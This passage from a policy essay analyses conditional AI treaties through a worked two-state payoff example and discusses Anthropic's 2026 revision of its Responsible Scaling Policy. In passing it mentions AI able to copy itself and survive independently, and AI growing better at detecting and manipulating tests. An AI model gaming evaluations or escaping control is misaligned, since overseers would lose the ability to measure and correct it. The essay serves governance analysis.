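An invented example shows why two governments might accept a conditional treaty when they can't agree on an immediate one. Suppose each state gives up 4 units of benefit by restricting AI development and, if the danger is real, avoids a loss of 10. Restrictions prevent the loss only if both states take part. State A thinks there is a 60% chance that the danger is real, and State B thinks there is a 10% chance. The table compares each treaty with no treaty.

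| Treaty | Value to State A | Value to State B |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions begin at once | 0.6 × 10 − 4 = +2 | 0.1 × 10 − 4 = −3 |
| Restrictions begin only if the danger is shown | 0.6 × (10 − 4) = +3.6 | 0.1 × (10 − 4) = +0.6 |

B refuses the immediate treaty, and A can't pay B to accept it, because A would gain only 2 and B would lose 3. But both would sign the conditional treaty. They can disagree about the danger today as long as they agree on what would demonstrate it.

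The second row assumes that the trigger always works in time. If it comes too late in some dangerous cases, and the treaty achieves nothing in those cases, the treaty's value to A falls in proportion. If the trigger is late in more than 44% of dangerous cases, the conditional treaty is worth less than 2 to A, and A would prefer the immediate treaty. But B still refuses the immediate treaty, so A must choose between the conditional treaty and nothing. A conditional treaty whose trigger was late in nine out of ten dangerous cases would still be worth 0.36 to A.

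A should therefore sign, unless signing makes a better treaty less likely. That could happen if B's leaders decided that the conditional treaty had solved the problem and stopped listening to warnings. B would accept immediate restrictions if it came to believe that the probability of danger was above 40%, so A has good reason to keep arguing its case to B after signing.

False alarms matter more to B. If the danger isn't real but the trigger goes off anyway, B loses 4 and gains nothing. B will sign only if the chance of this is below about 17%, even with a trigger that never misses a real danger. If the trigger is late in 44% of dangerous cases, the limit falls to about 9%. The designers can reassure A by making the trigger more sensitive, so that it catches more real dangers in time, but that will usually also produce more false alarms, which may drive B away.

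B also has to pay for the inspection system before the trigger goes off. With a perfect trigger, it would spend no more than 0.6, or 15% of the cost of restraint. If the trigger went off before the equipment was ready, the restrictions would come late however good the warning was.

### Anthropic's broken trigger

Anthropic had already tried to bind itself with triggers in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. For example, if a model could help someone make biological weapons, the company would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company also committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time.

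On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) said that capability levels set in advance had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

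This is discouraging for anyone who hopes better tests will settle the matter. Scholefield and colleagues describe the researcher Luca Righetti's proposal for tests that would convince policymakers beyond doubt, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with AI's help. Anthropic's trial seems to have been an attempt to produce that kind of evidence, but it left even the company that built the models unsure.

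Anthropic's two other stated reasons were that the political climate had turned against regulation and that some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

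Some conditional promises remained. Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model until it had a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe was contained, but only while it had a clear lead. If every competitor with a comparable model had strong precautions, Anthropic would also delay as needed to match them. It promised to publish regular reports on its models' risks, and it kept its existing safeguards.

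Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Pausing would also have been a credible signal that Anthropic thought the danger was serious, and reporting a high risk while carrying on won't have the same effect.

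Still, Williams and Freund mildly favour the change. They had never thought a pause likely, and since 2024 a footnote had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capability without equivalent safeguards. They also report that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would be so expensive. They would rather a company were honest about its constraints than leave a promise in place that it wouldn't honour.

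They are right about the value of honesty, but the episode still weakens the case for triggers. Anthropic wrote its own conditions, cared more about the danger than most developers, and abandoned the commitment before it ever had to pause. In 2024 it also downgraded one threshold, for AI that could copy itself and survive independently, to a "checkpoint", and in 2026 it removed another, for AI that could replace a junior researcher. Anthropic says it concluded that self-copying abilities at the level it had set didn't require the stricter safeguards. That may be true, but a rival government would find it hard to tell such an explanation from an excuse.

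### Would states keep to a trigger?

A treaty would deal with Anthropic's complaint about competitors, because it would bind them too. It would also be harder to rewrite than a company's policy, because one party can't change the text by itself. Anthropic issued three further versions of its policy between April and the end of May 2026.

But a treaty would make the ambiguity worse. Anthropic's staff could not agree with certainty on whether their own models had crossed a line, even though they had full access and worked for the same company. American and Chinese evaluators would have less access, less trust in each other and opposite interests. The country that was behind would want to stop sooner, while the leader would want more proof first.

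Governments and companies could also influence the tests. Scholefield and colleagues note that rewording a model's instructions can significantly change its score, so an institute that wanted its country's model to pass could choose instructions that brought out less of its ability. Anthropic warns that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. A trigger based on compute would be harder to manipulate, since inspectors could measure compute from outside, but it would be a poor measure of danger.

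Tests are also weaker evidence than people might expect. Bostrom models a test that fails a system with the same probability as its risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 20% risk would pass four times out of five, and one with a 10% risk nine times out of ten. Evaluators can identify a terrible system by repeating such a test, but they can't reliably use it to tell a 20% risk from a 10% risk. Bostrom also points out that even good tests help only if the people in charge let the results change their decisions.

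Governments might refuse to comply for ordinary reasons. In the two-state example, suppose that the trigger goes off and B now thinks the danger 50% likely. Restraint is worth an expected 5 to B, so B will comply if restraint still costs 4. But if B's economy has come to depend on AI and the cost has risen to 6, B will look for a way out. The treaty gave B years to build that dependence. This seems to me the most serious objection to triggers, because it applies even if neither government is dishonest or mistaken when it signs.

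A short provisional pause would help with some of this. Either side's evaluators could raise an alarm, and both countries would then suspend their largest training runs for three months while they examined the evidence together. If the loss of 4 in the example is spread evenly over ten years of restraint, B would lose only 0.1 from a three-month pause. B could accept that on much weaker evidence than it would want before a long halt, and each government would find it harder to justify breaking the treaty over such a small loss. However, a country that was behind could raise repeated alarms to slow the leader down. Six wasted pauses would cancel out everything B hoped to gain from the treaty, so the parties would have to limit how many alarms each side could raise.
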